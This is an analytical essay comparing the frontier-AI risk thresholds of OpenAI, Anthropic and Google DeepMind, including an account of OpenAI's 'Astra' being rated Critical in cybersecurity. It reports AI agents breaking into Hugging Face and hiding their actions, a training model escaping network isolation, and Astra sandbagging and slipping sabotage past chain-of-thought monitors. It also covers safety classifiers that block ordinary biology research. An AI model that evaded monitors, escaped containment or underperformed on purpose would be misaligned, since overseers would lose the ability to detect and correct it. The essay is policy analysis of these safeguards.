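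To decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, staff first run automated tests with pass marks set in advance. They use a version of the model that rarely refuses, because refusals would hide what it can do. The Safety Advisory Group reviews the results in a Capabilities Report and may ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or testing by outside experts. The final judgement is holistic, as at Google DeepMind. A separate Safeguards Report lists the protections against each route to severe harm. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group reviews both reports, assesses the remaining risk and advises the company's leaders, who decide.

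Outside checks became more conditional. In 2023 OpenAI promised that qualified independent parties would audit its scores at intervals set by the advisory group. Under version 2, it brings in outside evaluators if it thinks a deployment warrants deeper testing, and only "when available and feasible".

### How Astra came to be rated Critical

OpenAI prepared for the High biology threshold in 2025. In February 2026, the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, which the system card describes as a precaution. A model reached Critical about seven months later.

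On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, a model still in development. Staff had concluded this the night before, from tests over the previous few days. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent, including in training and evaluation. OpenAI's previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had been at the High level.

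In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Roughly 700 agents took part and tried to hide what they were doing, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can detect high-severity security flaws*. Astra was not involved. But Yeni Şafak also reports that an experimental version of Astra gained administrator-level control over parts of OpenAI's infrastructure during internal testing, and that staff did not notice immediately. Version 2 lists OpenAI's infrastructure among the systems that a Critical model might hack.

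The Hugging Face breach exposed a gap in the framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI was not monitoring the model responsible because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI later concluded from retrospective tests that the safeguards on its public products, which it had not applied to the evaluation, would have prevented the breach. At High, version 2 requires protection against misaligned models only for large-scale internal *deployment*, and it is unclear whether a test with hundreds of agents counts.

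OpenAI confirmed Astra's Critical designation on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark that tests whether models can develop exploits for known flaws. Because Astra might have seen the answers in training, staff built a new set from 20 newer, high-severity flaws in V8, a program that runs code in web browsers. Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far less text. It also found and used two flaws nobody had asked it to find. In expert-led assessments, it produced working exploits for previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

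These results are alarming, but they do not quite match the threshold. A browser and an operating system are not obviously "many" critical systems, and OpenAI does not explain how many it requires. OpenAI also summarises the threshold as a model working "without a person guiding each step", which is a little weaker than "without human intervention". OpenAI seems to have resolved the doubt by choosing the higher level, which was right because the threshold exists to prevent severe harm.

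### The safeguards and the release

OpenAI said that it needed to protect against people misusing Astra and against Astra taking harmful actions that nobody had authorised. To prevent misuse, it combined refusal training with automated classifiers, reviews of past conversations and stricter limits for accounts that seemed risky. In tests with jailbreaks for cyber requests, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Another layer still had to catch the remaining requests, about one in twelve.

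OpenAI built a test for unauthorised actions based on the Hugging Face breach. It gave models extremely hard hacking tasks and placed tempting targets in the surrounding systems. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach those targets in 56% of the tests that simulated the benchmark, and Astra never did. Astra also never tried to get round an automatic reviewer that had rejected one of its actions. The comparison is encouraging, but OpenAI built the test around a known failure and may also have become especially good at training that failure away.

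OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, alongside its *Safety overview* (2026). Some businesses got the model first, and developers and paying ChatGPT users were due to get it within days. OpenAI limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and planned to extend access through Daybreak, its programme for cyber defenders. Yeni Şafak reports that chief executive Sam Altman said that Astra had been through the White House's voluntary review and that officials had not requested changes to the safety measures.

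The overview also reports a weakness in one of the safeguards. OpenAI's monitoring relies partly on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. Astra can control this reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to write down anything incriminating. When testers instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got sabotage past OpenAI's internal monitors.

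OpenAI stresses that these results come mainly from tests in which it told the model to evade the monitors, and that Astra otherwise broke fewer rules than its predecessor. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, for instance, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. But the monitoring had also become less reliable, which makes the simulation weaker evidence of good behaviour. A model that reveals less in its reasoning could receive fewer flags because the monitors miss more.

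### Did OpenAI follow its own rule?

Version 2 set out fairly clearly what should happen when a model reached Critical. OpenAI did some of it:

| What version 2 said | What OpenAI did in 2026 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. | It announced a rewrite on 18 August, but designated Astra under the April 2025 text. |
| It would halt further development until it had specified safeguards and security that met a Critical standard. | It paused Astra work that fell short of new controls and some frontier training for two weeks, then continued smaller-scale work. It restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra on 28 August. |
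| It would have safeguards in place during development, against both malicious people and misaligned models. | It added stricter isolation, encrypted saved copies of the model, monitored its actions and reasoning, and required alignment tests before internal use. |
| It would release a model only once safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk. | It concluded on 1 September that they did, and released Astra on 3 September. |

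OpenAI can argue that it complied. The halt had to last only until the company had specified suitable safeguards, and it worked these out in August. The text does not require OpenAI to publish the Critical standard or add it to the framework before continuing. It also refers to a model that *has* the capability, and OpenAI did not formally decide that Astra had it until 1 September.

That last argument reveals a serious weakness in the rule. OpenAI decides when to designate a model as Critical, so it can finish the safeguards first and never have to halt. From 7 August, OpenAI believed that Astra might be Critical, and it had no published standard for a Critical model. Following the plain sense of the rule would have meant stopping all work that made Astra more capable until it had one. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both have procedures for applying a threshold's safeguards to a model that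 might have crossed it. OpenAI applied stronger safeguards in August but did not apply the halt.

It is also hard to tell what standard Astra met. Under version 2, staff identify a way to measure each safeguard and an "efficacy threshold" that it must reach. OpenAI announced that Astra refused 91.5% of the jailbreak requests, but didn't say what percentage it had to refuse. Readers therefore know that Astra's safeguards are better than GPT-5.6 Sol's, but not whether they are good enough for a more dangerous model.

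The framework did affect OpenAI's actions, although the company did not carry out the halt it had promised. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, restricted what most customers could do with the model, and accepted substantial costs. Constantin reports that one new monitoring system, which aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity, adds about 20% to the computing power needed. OpenAI made the system compulsory for reinforcement learning (training by reward) on all models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

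The closest thing to that halt came later, after a model in training got around OpenAI's network isolation on 20 September and gained limited internet access. OpenAI responded by stopping training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. This stop was broader than the one the Critical designation had led to.

On 5 November, OpenAI released a second model rated Critical, GPT-6 Cyber, to a small group of vetted customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla, the browser's maker, classed as high severity. Mozilla has begun to release fixes. The model also helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and 588 of these flaws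 were new. These abilities make the model valuable to defenders, but an attacker could use them to do a lot of damage.

### The unfinished rewrite

OpenAI announced the rewrite on 18 August, saying the framework no longer suited the systems it was building. More than three months later, it did not appear to have published a new version. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated 17 November, still assesses models in the three tracked categories of 2025. It includes tests for both biology thresholds, for Critical in cybersecurity and for High in self-improvement. OpenAI's separate Frontier Governance Framework (2026) explains how its practices fit new laws, but the company calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach.

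Its other publications hint at what may change. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI would like these documents to become full safety cases, though it calls this an "aspirational north star" because AI is harder to predict than aircraft or nuclear plants. OpenAI said it was working on a framework to codify the practice. Such a rule would apply earlier than Google DeepMind's, which requires a safety case only at a critical level.

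OpenAI's statement of 18 November, *Managing frontier AI risk*, organises the company's protections by stage of use. OpenAI contains models in isolated environments during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely during internal deployment, and guards against large-scale misuse and misalignment after release. IT之家 adds that the training environments for frontier models no longer have live internet access. Once staff start using a model, it may have access to the internet, company messages and code, so OpenAI relies more on alignment and monitoring. A new "Control Room" can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of being told to.

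This approach addresses the problem that the Hugging Face breach exposed, because misjudging one model's abilities does less harm if isolation and monitoring apply to every frontier model in training. But the 35 seconds start only when a person or system orders the stop. If an alert takes most of half an hour to arrive, a fast agent could do a great deal before then.

The statement describes safeguards and does not appear to replace the thresholds. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) describes a broader proposal on thresholds that OpenAI made on 30 November. OpenAI wants developers to agree on limits to how far AI may surpass human abilities, and to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. The first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI suggests comparing models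 by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and by other tests.

Perplexity measures general ability, so developers could use it to spot a more powerful model before anyone has worked out which dangerous tasks the model can do. For the same reason, perplexity can't replace tests for cyber attacks or biological weapons. A limit based on monitoring would also have called into question the release of Astra, which OpenAI reported at the time was harder to monitor than the model before it.

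## Would the three companies classify the same model alike?

The three companies would probably agree about a model that helps novices make a known biological weapon. They would agree less often about models that are good at hacking or speed up AI research. Each company classifies only its own models, so a comparison has to start from their definitions. The table uses the latest published policies: version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework and version 2 of OpenAI's.

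| Threshold | Who gets help | Baseline | Severity of harm | Number given | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology: Anthropic, non-novel weapons | People with a basic technical background | Not stated | "Serious potential for catastrophic damages" | None | ASL-3 protections or better |
| Biology: OpenAI, High | People with basic relevant training | Tools of 2021 | Severe | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars lost | High-standard security; protection against misuse before external release |
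| Biology: Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | No generative AI | "Severe scale" | None | Security level 2+; safeguards and a safety case before external release |
| Biology: Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-resourced team | Best AI of 2023 | At least comparable to Covid-19 | Millions of dollars for the team; perhaps hundreds of scarce experts | ASL-3-strength protections for more uses; advice to policymakers |
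| Biology: OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody if the model does the work alone | Tools of 2021 | Comparable to the most dangerous known agents | Possibly millions of deaths | Halt development until Critical safeguards are specified |
| Cyber: Anthropic | No threshold | – | – | – | – |
| Cyber: OpenAI, High | Attackers in general | Tools of 2021 | Severe | As for biology | As for biology, plus protection against misalignment in large-scale internal use |
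| Cyber: OpenAI, Critical | Anyone, since the model works alone | Tools of 2021 | Catastrophe caused by a single actor | None for "many" systems | Halt, as for biology |
| Cyber: Google DeepMind, uplift 1 | Not stated | No generative AI | "Severe scale" | None | As for CBRN uplift 1 |
| AI research: Anthropic | The developer | The expected rate, and the fastest sustained rate without much help from AI | Threats to international security or the balance of power | Twice the rate of progress, or full automation at up to 5 times the cost | Security research, logging, alignment checks, externally reviewed Risk Reports |
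| AI research: OpenAI, High | OpenAI's researchers | 2024 | An early sign of acceleration | One assistant per researcher | High-standard security |
| AI research: OpenAI, Critical | OpenAI | 2024 | Oversight may fail to keep up | One-fifth of the time, for several months | Halt, as for biology |
| AI research: Google DeepMind, acceleration 1 | AI developers | "Historical rates" | May reach a severe scale | None | Security level 3; safeguards and a safety case, also for high-risk internal use |
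| AI research: Google DeepMind, automation 1 | A Google research team | The team's own cost | May reach a severe scale | "Approximately comparable" cost | As for acceleration, with security level 4 |

### Who counts as a novice

Anthropic and OpenAI specify the training of the people a model must help, while Google DeepMind specifies their resources. A well-funded group of engineering graduates who know no biology has the basic technical background that Anthropic requires. The group may lack the *relevant* background that OpenAI requires, and Google DeepMind may consider it too well resourced. A trained virologist with little money fits Google DeepMind's definition but is too skilled for the lower biology thresholds of Anthropic and OpenAI.

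If a model stronger than Gemini 3 Pro likewise helped trained users more than novices, it might reach Google DeepMind's level before Anthropic's or OpenAI's.

Anthropic also requires that the model help people both obtain a weapon and use it, while OpenAI requires only that it help them create one. If a model could coach a beginner through producing a toxin but not through dispersing it, OpenAI would have grounds to rate it High, while Anthropic could reasonably say it had not reached its threshold. Only Google DeepMind has a threshold for radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI treats them as a research category, in which it would heighten safeguards in consultation with the US government, and Anthropic's current thresholds don't cover them.

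The baselines matter less for biology than the table suggests. METR wrote that language models were still not substantially better than a search engine for this purpose in August 2024. If that is right, a company gets much the same result whether it compares a new model with the tools of 2021, the AI of 2023 or a world without generative AI.

### Three biology decisions in 2025

Between May and August 2025, each company released a model that it could not confidently place below its biology threshold.

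Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards on 22 May, eight days after version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) took effect. The system card for Opus 4 describes a trial in which people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Participants with only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who also had Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63%. Anthropic said it had not determined that the model had passed the threshold requiring ASL-3, but it could not rule this out as it had for earlier models. On the same day, it released the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2.

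OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and operate a computer, on 17 July and treated it as High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI's biology tests follow five stages, from the idea for a weapon to its release. They cover both the information a model gives and its ability to use tools, for example to order materials online, so an agent raises more concern than a chatbot with the same knowledge. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and called the High classification precautionary.

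On 1 August, Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which spends longer reasoning than the ordinary Gemini 2.5 models, to subscribers of its most expensive plan. According to the model card, the model had enough technical knowledge in certain CBRN scenarios and stages to reach the alert threshold. Google DeepMind could not at first rule out that the model had also reached the critical level, but later ruled this out. The critical level was then defined by version 2.0 as a substantial increase in a poorly resourced actor's ability to cause mass casualties, and the "severe scale" wording was introduced a month later.

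All three companies acted without proof that their model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic and OpenAI applied all the safeguards for the threshold without deciding whether the model had reached it. Google DeepMind had an alert threshold for this situation, so it could respond to Deep Think without declaring that the model had reached the critical level. When the evidence is unclear, a model's classification therefore depends heavily on whether the company requires proof that the model has reached the threshold or proof that it hasn't.

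Judging by the Opus 4 trial, OpenAI would probably have rated that model High. The control group had the internet but no chatbot, which is close to OpenAI's baseline of 2021 tools, and the model made a large difference to people's plans. Google DeepMind would have found the result harder to use, because its staff would have had to estimate how much a better plan increases someone's ability to cause mass casualties. A plan that earns 63% of the marks may still fail in the laboratory, and nobody can work out from the scores how many plans would have succeeded.

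Most users probably noticed little of these safeguards in 2025. Anthropic aimed its new classifiers at a narrow set of dangerous topics and could exempt vetted users. OpenAI used a fast classifier to pick out biological content in conversations, and a reasoning model then judged whether the user should see the answer. Google said Deep Think refused harmless requests more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, though this may have been unrelated to its CBRN safeguards.

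The restrictions have since become much more visible, and how a company classifies its models now matters to biologists. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 blocks most biology research tasks and an older model, Opus 5, answers instead. Organisations that need the less restricted Mythos 5.2 for such work can apply to a verification programme. Even so, Fable 5.2 blocked about 40% fewer biology requests in early testing than Fable 5.1.

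The companies' judgements have also diverged. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and no longer relied on being unable to rule the threshold out. In October, Google DeepMind said only that it could not rule out that Gemini 4 Argon was approaching its CBRN level. The two models may differ in ability, but the definitions alone could produce this gap. Anthropic needs to find only significant help with a sufficiently dangerous weapon, whereas Google DeepMind must also conclude that the help adds expected harm at a severe scale.

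### How much faster is "faster"?

For AI research, two of the companies give numbers that can be put on a common scale. In an example from Anthropic, a developer triples its computing power in a year and also gets three times as much out of each unit of it. Together these make a 9-fold "effective scaleup". Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one. The gains multiply, so the result is 9 × 9, or 81-fold. More generally,

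gain in one year = 9<sup>s</sup>

where *s* is the speed of progress relative to the baseline.

OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI research includes developing a new generation of model, a step like the one from o1 to o3, in one-fifth of the time it took in 2024. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies about 20 weeks in 2024. Progress would then be five times as fast, so Anthropic's baseline of a ninefold gain per year would become a gain of 9<sup>5</sup>, or 59,049-fold.

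OpenAI does not use that figure, and it requires the pace to last only "several months". At five times the normal speed, three months would produce 15 months of ordinary progress, or about a 16-fold gain. Six months would produce 30 months of ordinary progress, or a 243-fold gain.

| Speed of progress | Gain in one year | What it corresponds to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9-fold | Ordinary progress in Anthropic's example |
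| 1.3 | 17-fold | Progress 30% faster |
| 1.9 | 65-fold | METR's estimate for Anthropic since October 2025 |
| 2 | 81-fold | Anthropic's threshold |
| 5 | 59,049-fold | OpenAI's Critical pace, if it lasted a year |

Google DeepMind's acceleration level can't be placed in this table, because progress "substantially" faster than historical rates could mean anything from the second row down. The conversion is also rough. METR's figure comes from an index of benchmark scores, OpenAI counts generations of models, and Anthropic's example is about computing power and efficiency, and these measures need not rise together. Still, the table shows how quickly small differences in speed compound. METR's 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, reported by The Indian Express, would mean a gain of between 27-fold and 470-fold in a year.

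Doubling the pace of AI progress would take more than twice the usual progress in methods, because researchers can improve methods much faster than anyone can build data centres. If computing power still only tripled during the year, better methods would have to supply a 27-fold gain to reach 81-fold overall, which is three years of normal progress in methods. The pace in OpenAI's threshold, kept up for a year, would require nine years' worth. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused Anthropic's recent acceleration, so the calculation that assumes normal compute growth is more relevant.

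OpenAI's High threshold is about how much help researchers get, whereas Anthropic's is about how fast models improve. Anthropic warns that doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double progress. In informal polls and interviews, Anthropic staff using its most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, but progress was only about twice as fast. People may well overestimate their own productivity, and the 12-fold figure is for a newer model than those in use for most of the period METR measured. But even a much smaller boost might match the effect of a good research engineer assistant, so a company could reach OpenAI's High threshold well before Anthropic's.

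The companies would also measure from different baselines. OpenAI uses 2024. Anthropic uses progress made without significant contributions from AI, and requires progress to be twice as fast as both the rate it would expect under that condition and the fastest such rate it has observed over at least three model generations. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, according to thezvi. If AI was already speeding up research during that period, METR's estimate would understate the increase over research without AI.

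Zinner reports that Anthropic relied on a forecast when it declared in November 2026 that it had met its threshold. Google DeepMind's acceleration level counts only past use, so the company could treat such a forecast only as a reason for an alert. OpenAI would need either months of fivefold progress or a superhuman research scientist to rate a model Critical. On the same evidence, Anthropic would say that the threshold had been met, OpenAI would probably rate the model High, and Google DeepMind would have to decide whether "about twice as fast" is "substantially" faster. I would be surprised if it decided that it wasn't, but the wording allows that.

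Even a numerical threshold requires a lot of judgement to apply. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the confidential evidence METR saw had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot weigh the interpretations for themselves.

### What an automated researcher may cost

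Anthropic and Google DeepMind also judge automated research by whether AI could replace the researchers, and both add a condition on cost. Without that condition, a system that did a day's work for a million dollars would count, although nobody would use it much.

Suppose a company's research scientists and engineers cost $100 million a year, and an AI system could do all their work for $400 million. The system would meet Anthropic's condition, which allows up to five times the human cost. It would fail Google DeepMind's, because four times the cost is not "approximately comparable". OpenAI would classify a superhuman AI research scientist as Critical however much it cost to run.

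Anthropic's wider limit gives it more warning. If the cost of running such a system halved every six months (a rate invented for illustration), it would fall from five times the human cost to the same cost in about 14 months. Anthropic would consider its threshold met at the start of that period, and Google DeepMind would consider its own met near the end.

Google DeepMind's condition covers "all-inclusive" costs, but it does not say whether these include experiments, which can cost more than staff in AI research. If they do, the condition may be easier to meet than it seems. Suppose a team spends $10 million on salaries and $40 million on computing power for experiments. An AI that replaced the staff for $30 million and ran the same experiments would cost three times as much as the people, but the total would rise only from $50 million to $70 million, or 1.4 times. Google DeepMind might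 call that comparable.

Google DeepMind's "any team" more likely means "every team". On that reading, the two companies require about the same amount of automation, and Anthropic's threshold is easier to reach. If "any team" means at least one team, Google DeepMind's threshold could be easier to reach. A system that replaced a single small team at the same cost would then reach automation level 1, but it would not reach Anthropic's threshold, which requires a replacement for Anthropic's entire research and engineering staff.

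### One invented model

Suppose a company has built a model that gives beginners strong help in making a known biological weapon, finds zero-day flaws in well-protected software when a skilled person works with it, and has made the company's AI research 30% faster.

| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Non-novel weapons threshold reached | High | Probably the critical level, otherwise the tracked level |
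| Cyber | No threshold | Probably High; possibly Critical | Open |
| AI research | Not reached, unless the company expects a doubling | Not Critical; probably not High | Acceleration open; automation not reached |

In biology, whether the companies agree depends on how deadly a weapon the model could help someone make. If an attack with the weapon could kill 100,000 people, all three would place the model at a threshold that calls for strong safeguards. If it would kill about 200, they might disagree. OpenAI could still rate the model High because it helps novices create a known threat, although 200 deaths fall short of its definition of severe harm. Anthropic could say that the weapon lacks the potential for catastrophic damage. Google DeepMind could place the model at its tracked level, which covers significant but not severe harm, and would then need no safety case.

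In cyber security, the classification depends on what the expert does. If the expert only chooses a target and checks the result, the model might be Critical under the looser wording OpenAI used for Astra, which rules out only a person guiding each step. The model would be High under the original definition, which rules out any human intervention. If the expert has to write the exploits, the model is probably High at most.

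Google DeepMind's cyber level covers help given to a human attacker, so the model could reach it if the attacks were damaging enough, even with a score of zero in the company's simulated attacks.

Anthropic would not have to classify the model's cyber abilities, though it would probably restrict them. Its practice with Claude Fable suggests that it might let the public use the model to find vulnerabilities but not to exploit them. Anthropic let all users of Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities in source code, while Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 blocks penetration testing and exploit writing.

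For AI research, "30% faster" could describe either the researchers' output or the progress of the models. If it describes output, progress has probably sped up by less than 30%. If it describes progress, the yearly gain is 17-fold instead of 9-fold, far below the 81-fold in Anthropic's example. The model could still meet Anthropic's threshold if the company expected the model's successors to double the pace of progress. OpenAI would have to decide whether 30% matches the effect of giving every researcher a capable engineer as an assistant. I expect such an assistant would add more than that, but OpenAI doesn't give an equivalent percentage.

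Google DeepMind's classification may depend on which years count as historical. Suppose progress in 2025 was already 1.5 times as fast as in 2022. If a model then sped progress up by a further 30%, that would be a modest increase over 2025, but progress would be 1.95 times as fast as in 2022, almost double.

None of the companies would have to withhold this model permanently, however they classified it. Anthropic would apply ASL-3 protections. OpenAI would need High-standard security and protection against misuse before release. Because it would rate the model High in cyber, it would also need protection against misalignment in large-scale internal use. OpenAI already monitors its frontier models in every internal deployment that uses tools, so this last requirement would add less than it once did. If Google DeepMind placed the model at a critical level, it would aim for security level 2+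 and write a safety case before release.

The requirements might change again if a competitor had already released an equally capable model with weaker protections. Google DeepMind could count this in its model's favour. OpenAI could lower its safeguards only if it had rigorously confirmed the competitor's release and judged that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

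The description of the model also leaves out whether it can deceive the people who oversee it. If it can, Google DeepMind's tracked level for stealth, OpenAI's research category for undermining safeguards and Anthropic's misalignment threshold could all apply. Whether Anthropic's threshold applied would also depend on how much access the company planned to give the model, which no test could reveal.

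## What is gained and lost by setting a threshold per domain instead of broad tiers?

A model can be dangerous in one domain and harmless in another. Setting a threshold per domain lets a developer match its safeguards to each danger, which wastes less effort than protecting the whole model according to one broad tier. But broad tiers protect better against mistakes in the tests.

The case for separate thresholds is that most safeguards address only specific risks. Monitoring inside the company, for example, won't stop a customer who wants to make a toxin. A developer with separate thresholds also has to justify each safeguard. Google DeepMind gives separate reasons for moderate security around a manipulative model and very strong security around a model that automates AI research, so a critic can accept one and reject the other. Version 2.1 of Anthropic's policy also required ASL-3 protection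 against both misuse and theft for a model that could help people with basic technical training make CBRN weapons, but only the protection against theft, plus a written case on misalignment, for a model that could do an entry-level researcher's job.

A tier is a single number that staff, customers and legislators can remember. A security team can spend two years building towards one standard without guessing which threshold a model will cross first, and an auditor can check one list. The most important advantage of tiers is that all the safeguards rise together, so they can protect against a danger even when the test for it is weak.

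Both designs can be defended as proportionate. In 2025, Anthropic defended its levels by arguing that they put the strictest safeguards on the riskiest models and left more freedom for the others. Per-domain thresholds apply the same idea within a single model.

### How much a single grade leaves out

Suppose a developer grades models as low, middle or top in biology, cyber security, manipulation and AI research. There are 3<sup>4</sup>, or 81, possible profiles. If the highest grade in any domain sets the tier, as in OpenAI's first scorecard, the profiles divide as follows:

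| Tier | Profiles | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 1 | Low in all four domains |
| Middle | 15 | 2<sup>4</sup> profiles with no top grade, minus the one above |
| Top | 65 | 81 − 16 |

Four-fifths of the profiles, 65 in all, end up in the top tier. Of these, 32 have a top grade in only one domain, and one has a top grade in all four. So a model that is dangerous only in biology gets the same label as a model that is dangerous in all four domains.

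Adding a fifth domain would put 211 of 243 profiles, or 87%, in the top tier. Tiers therefore give developers a bad incentive to keep their lists of domains short.

The count exaggerates the loss because the profiles are not equally likely. General improvements tend to raise a model's abilities in several domains at once. If all four always rose together, only three profiles would occur and the tier would lose no information. Real models seem less even. Google DeepMind could not rule out that Gemini 4 Argon was approaching the critical levels for biology and cyber attacks, but it found no significant end-to-end acceleration of its AI research.

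### What the extra protection costs

The table shows what safeguards might cost per year, in millions of dollars, for a hypothetical model with a top grade in biology, a middle grade in cyber security and low grades in the other two domains. All the figures are invented.

| Safeguard | Separate thresholds | Top tier |
|---|---|---|
| Biology filters and user checks | 20 | 20 |
| Cyber filters and user checks | 6 | 30 |
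| Detection of mass manipulation | 0 | 10 |
| Monitoring of the model inside the company | 0 | 40 |
| Security for the weights | 15 | 100 |
| **Total** | **41** | **200** |

The tier costs almost five times as much, and security accounts for more than half of the difference. The top tier's security has to be strong enough to protect a model that automates AI research, which a well-resourced state might try to steal. By Google DeepMind's reasoning, a model dangerous only in biology needs much less security.

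Besides costing money, the monitoring system that Constantin describes at OpenAI takes about 20% more computing power, which the company could otherwise use for research or customers. Unnecessary filters also block scientists with harmless questions.

Separate thresholds probably save less than the table shows. Once a company has classifiers and a team to review suspicious accounts for biology, extending them to cyber security costs less than starting again.

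Security is also hard to divide by domain, because a model has only one set of weights. If the model crosses one threshold that calls for security level 2+ and another that calls for level 4, the weights need level 4. For security, Google DeepMind's five critical levels therefore work much like a three-step scale. The scheme differs from broad tiers mainly in its deployment safeguards and in having a stated reason for each step.

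### What the extra protection buys

The additional $159 million is wasted only if the tests are right. Suppose a model has reached the top level in all four domains, and each domain's test has an independent 20% chance of missing it. With separate thresholds, the developer applies all four sets of safeguards only if every test detects the top level, which has a probability of 0.8<sup>4</sup>, or 41%. With a tier, the developer applies all four sets if at least one test detects it, which has a probability of 1 − 0.2<sup>4</sup>, or 99.8%.

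False alarms lead to more unnecessary safeguards under a tier. If a harmless model has a 5% chance of failing each of four independent tests, it has about a 19% chance of failing at least one. A single false alarm makes the developer apply one unnecessary set of safeguards under separate thresholds, but the whole package under a tier.

The assumption that the tests fail independently favours the tier. Poor prompting could spoil all four tests, as could a model that recognises them and deliberately does badly. If the tests always failed together, both designs would protect the public 80% of the time. The real advantage of a tier is between these two cases, and nobody has measured it.

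Even a small reduction in risk could justify the cost of the extra safeguards. OpenAI counts damage of hundreds of billions of dollars as severe, and the safeguards would pay for themselves if they lowered the yearly chance of a $200 billion catastrophe by about 1 in 1,260. People will still prefer separate thresholds unless they distrust the tests, in which case they will want something closer to a tier.

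### Abilities that are dangerous together

Separate thresholds can miss a danger that comes from two abilities combined. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) estimates the expected harm from one kind of attack by multiplying the yearly number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm per success. A model that is good at hacking raises the chance of success, and one that can work for long periods without supervision raises the number of attempts. In the following example, again with invented figures, each successful attack does $1 million of damage.

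| Model | Attempts a year | Chance of success | Expected harm | Added by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1% | $10 million | – |
| Skilled hacker, not autonomous | 1,000 | 3% | $30 million | $20 million |
| Autonomous, no better at hacking | 10,000 | 1% | $100 million | $90 million |
| Both | 10,000 | 3% | $300 million | $290 million |

The two abilities add a total of $110 million of harm when counted separately, but $290 million when a single model has both. A developer that assessed each ability alone against a $200 million limit would find that neither exceeds it. Separate limits therefore work badly when abilities multiply each other's harm, although they work well enough when the harms only add up.

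Loss of control, in which people can no longer restrain or correct an AI system, probably depends on even more abilities. Proposed lists include hacking, persuasion, scheming and understanding other minds. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) finds no clear consensus on which abilities and tendencies such a system would need, or how strong they would have to be. It also notes that the companies did not frame their thresholds for related abilities, such as AI research, in terms of this risk.

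One remedy is to write the combination of capabilities into the threshold. OpenAI's Critical level for cyber security requires both hacking skill and the ability to work without human intervention. Google DeepMind's tracked level for misalignment combines stealth with situational awareness, and Anthropic's misalignment threshold combines access, autonomy and subterfuge. This remedy only covers combinations that someone has thought of in advance.

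Developers can also assess general abilities that matter in every domain. Google DeepMind assesses agency, among others, but sets no level for it, so a sharp rise in agency triggers nothing by itself. In 2025, Anthropic had a general trigger, at least for autonomy. If a model could do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours, the company would aim to have its ASL-3 security ready or nearly ready, and start testing for full automation of entry-level research. Anthropic regarded this level of autonomy as a step towards several dangerous abilities, including self-replication. Its current policy has no equivalent, which is a pity, because the checkpoint was easy to understand and did not depend on predicting exactly how an autonomous model would do harm.

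### Harms that nobody listed

A list of domains also leaves out some threats. Of the twelve company policies that METR compared in December 2025, eleven covered biological or chemical weapons, but only Google DeepMind's and NVIDIA's named persuasion or manipulation as a threat.

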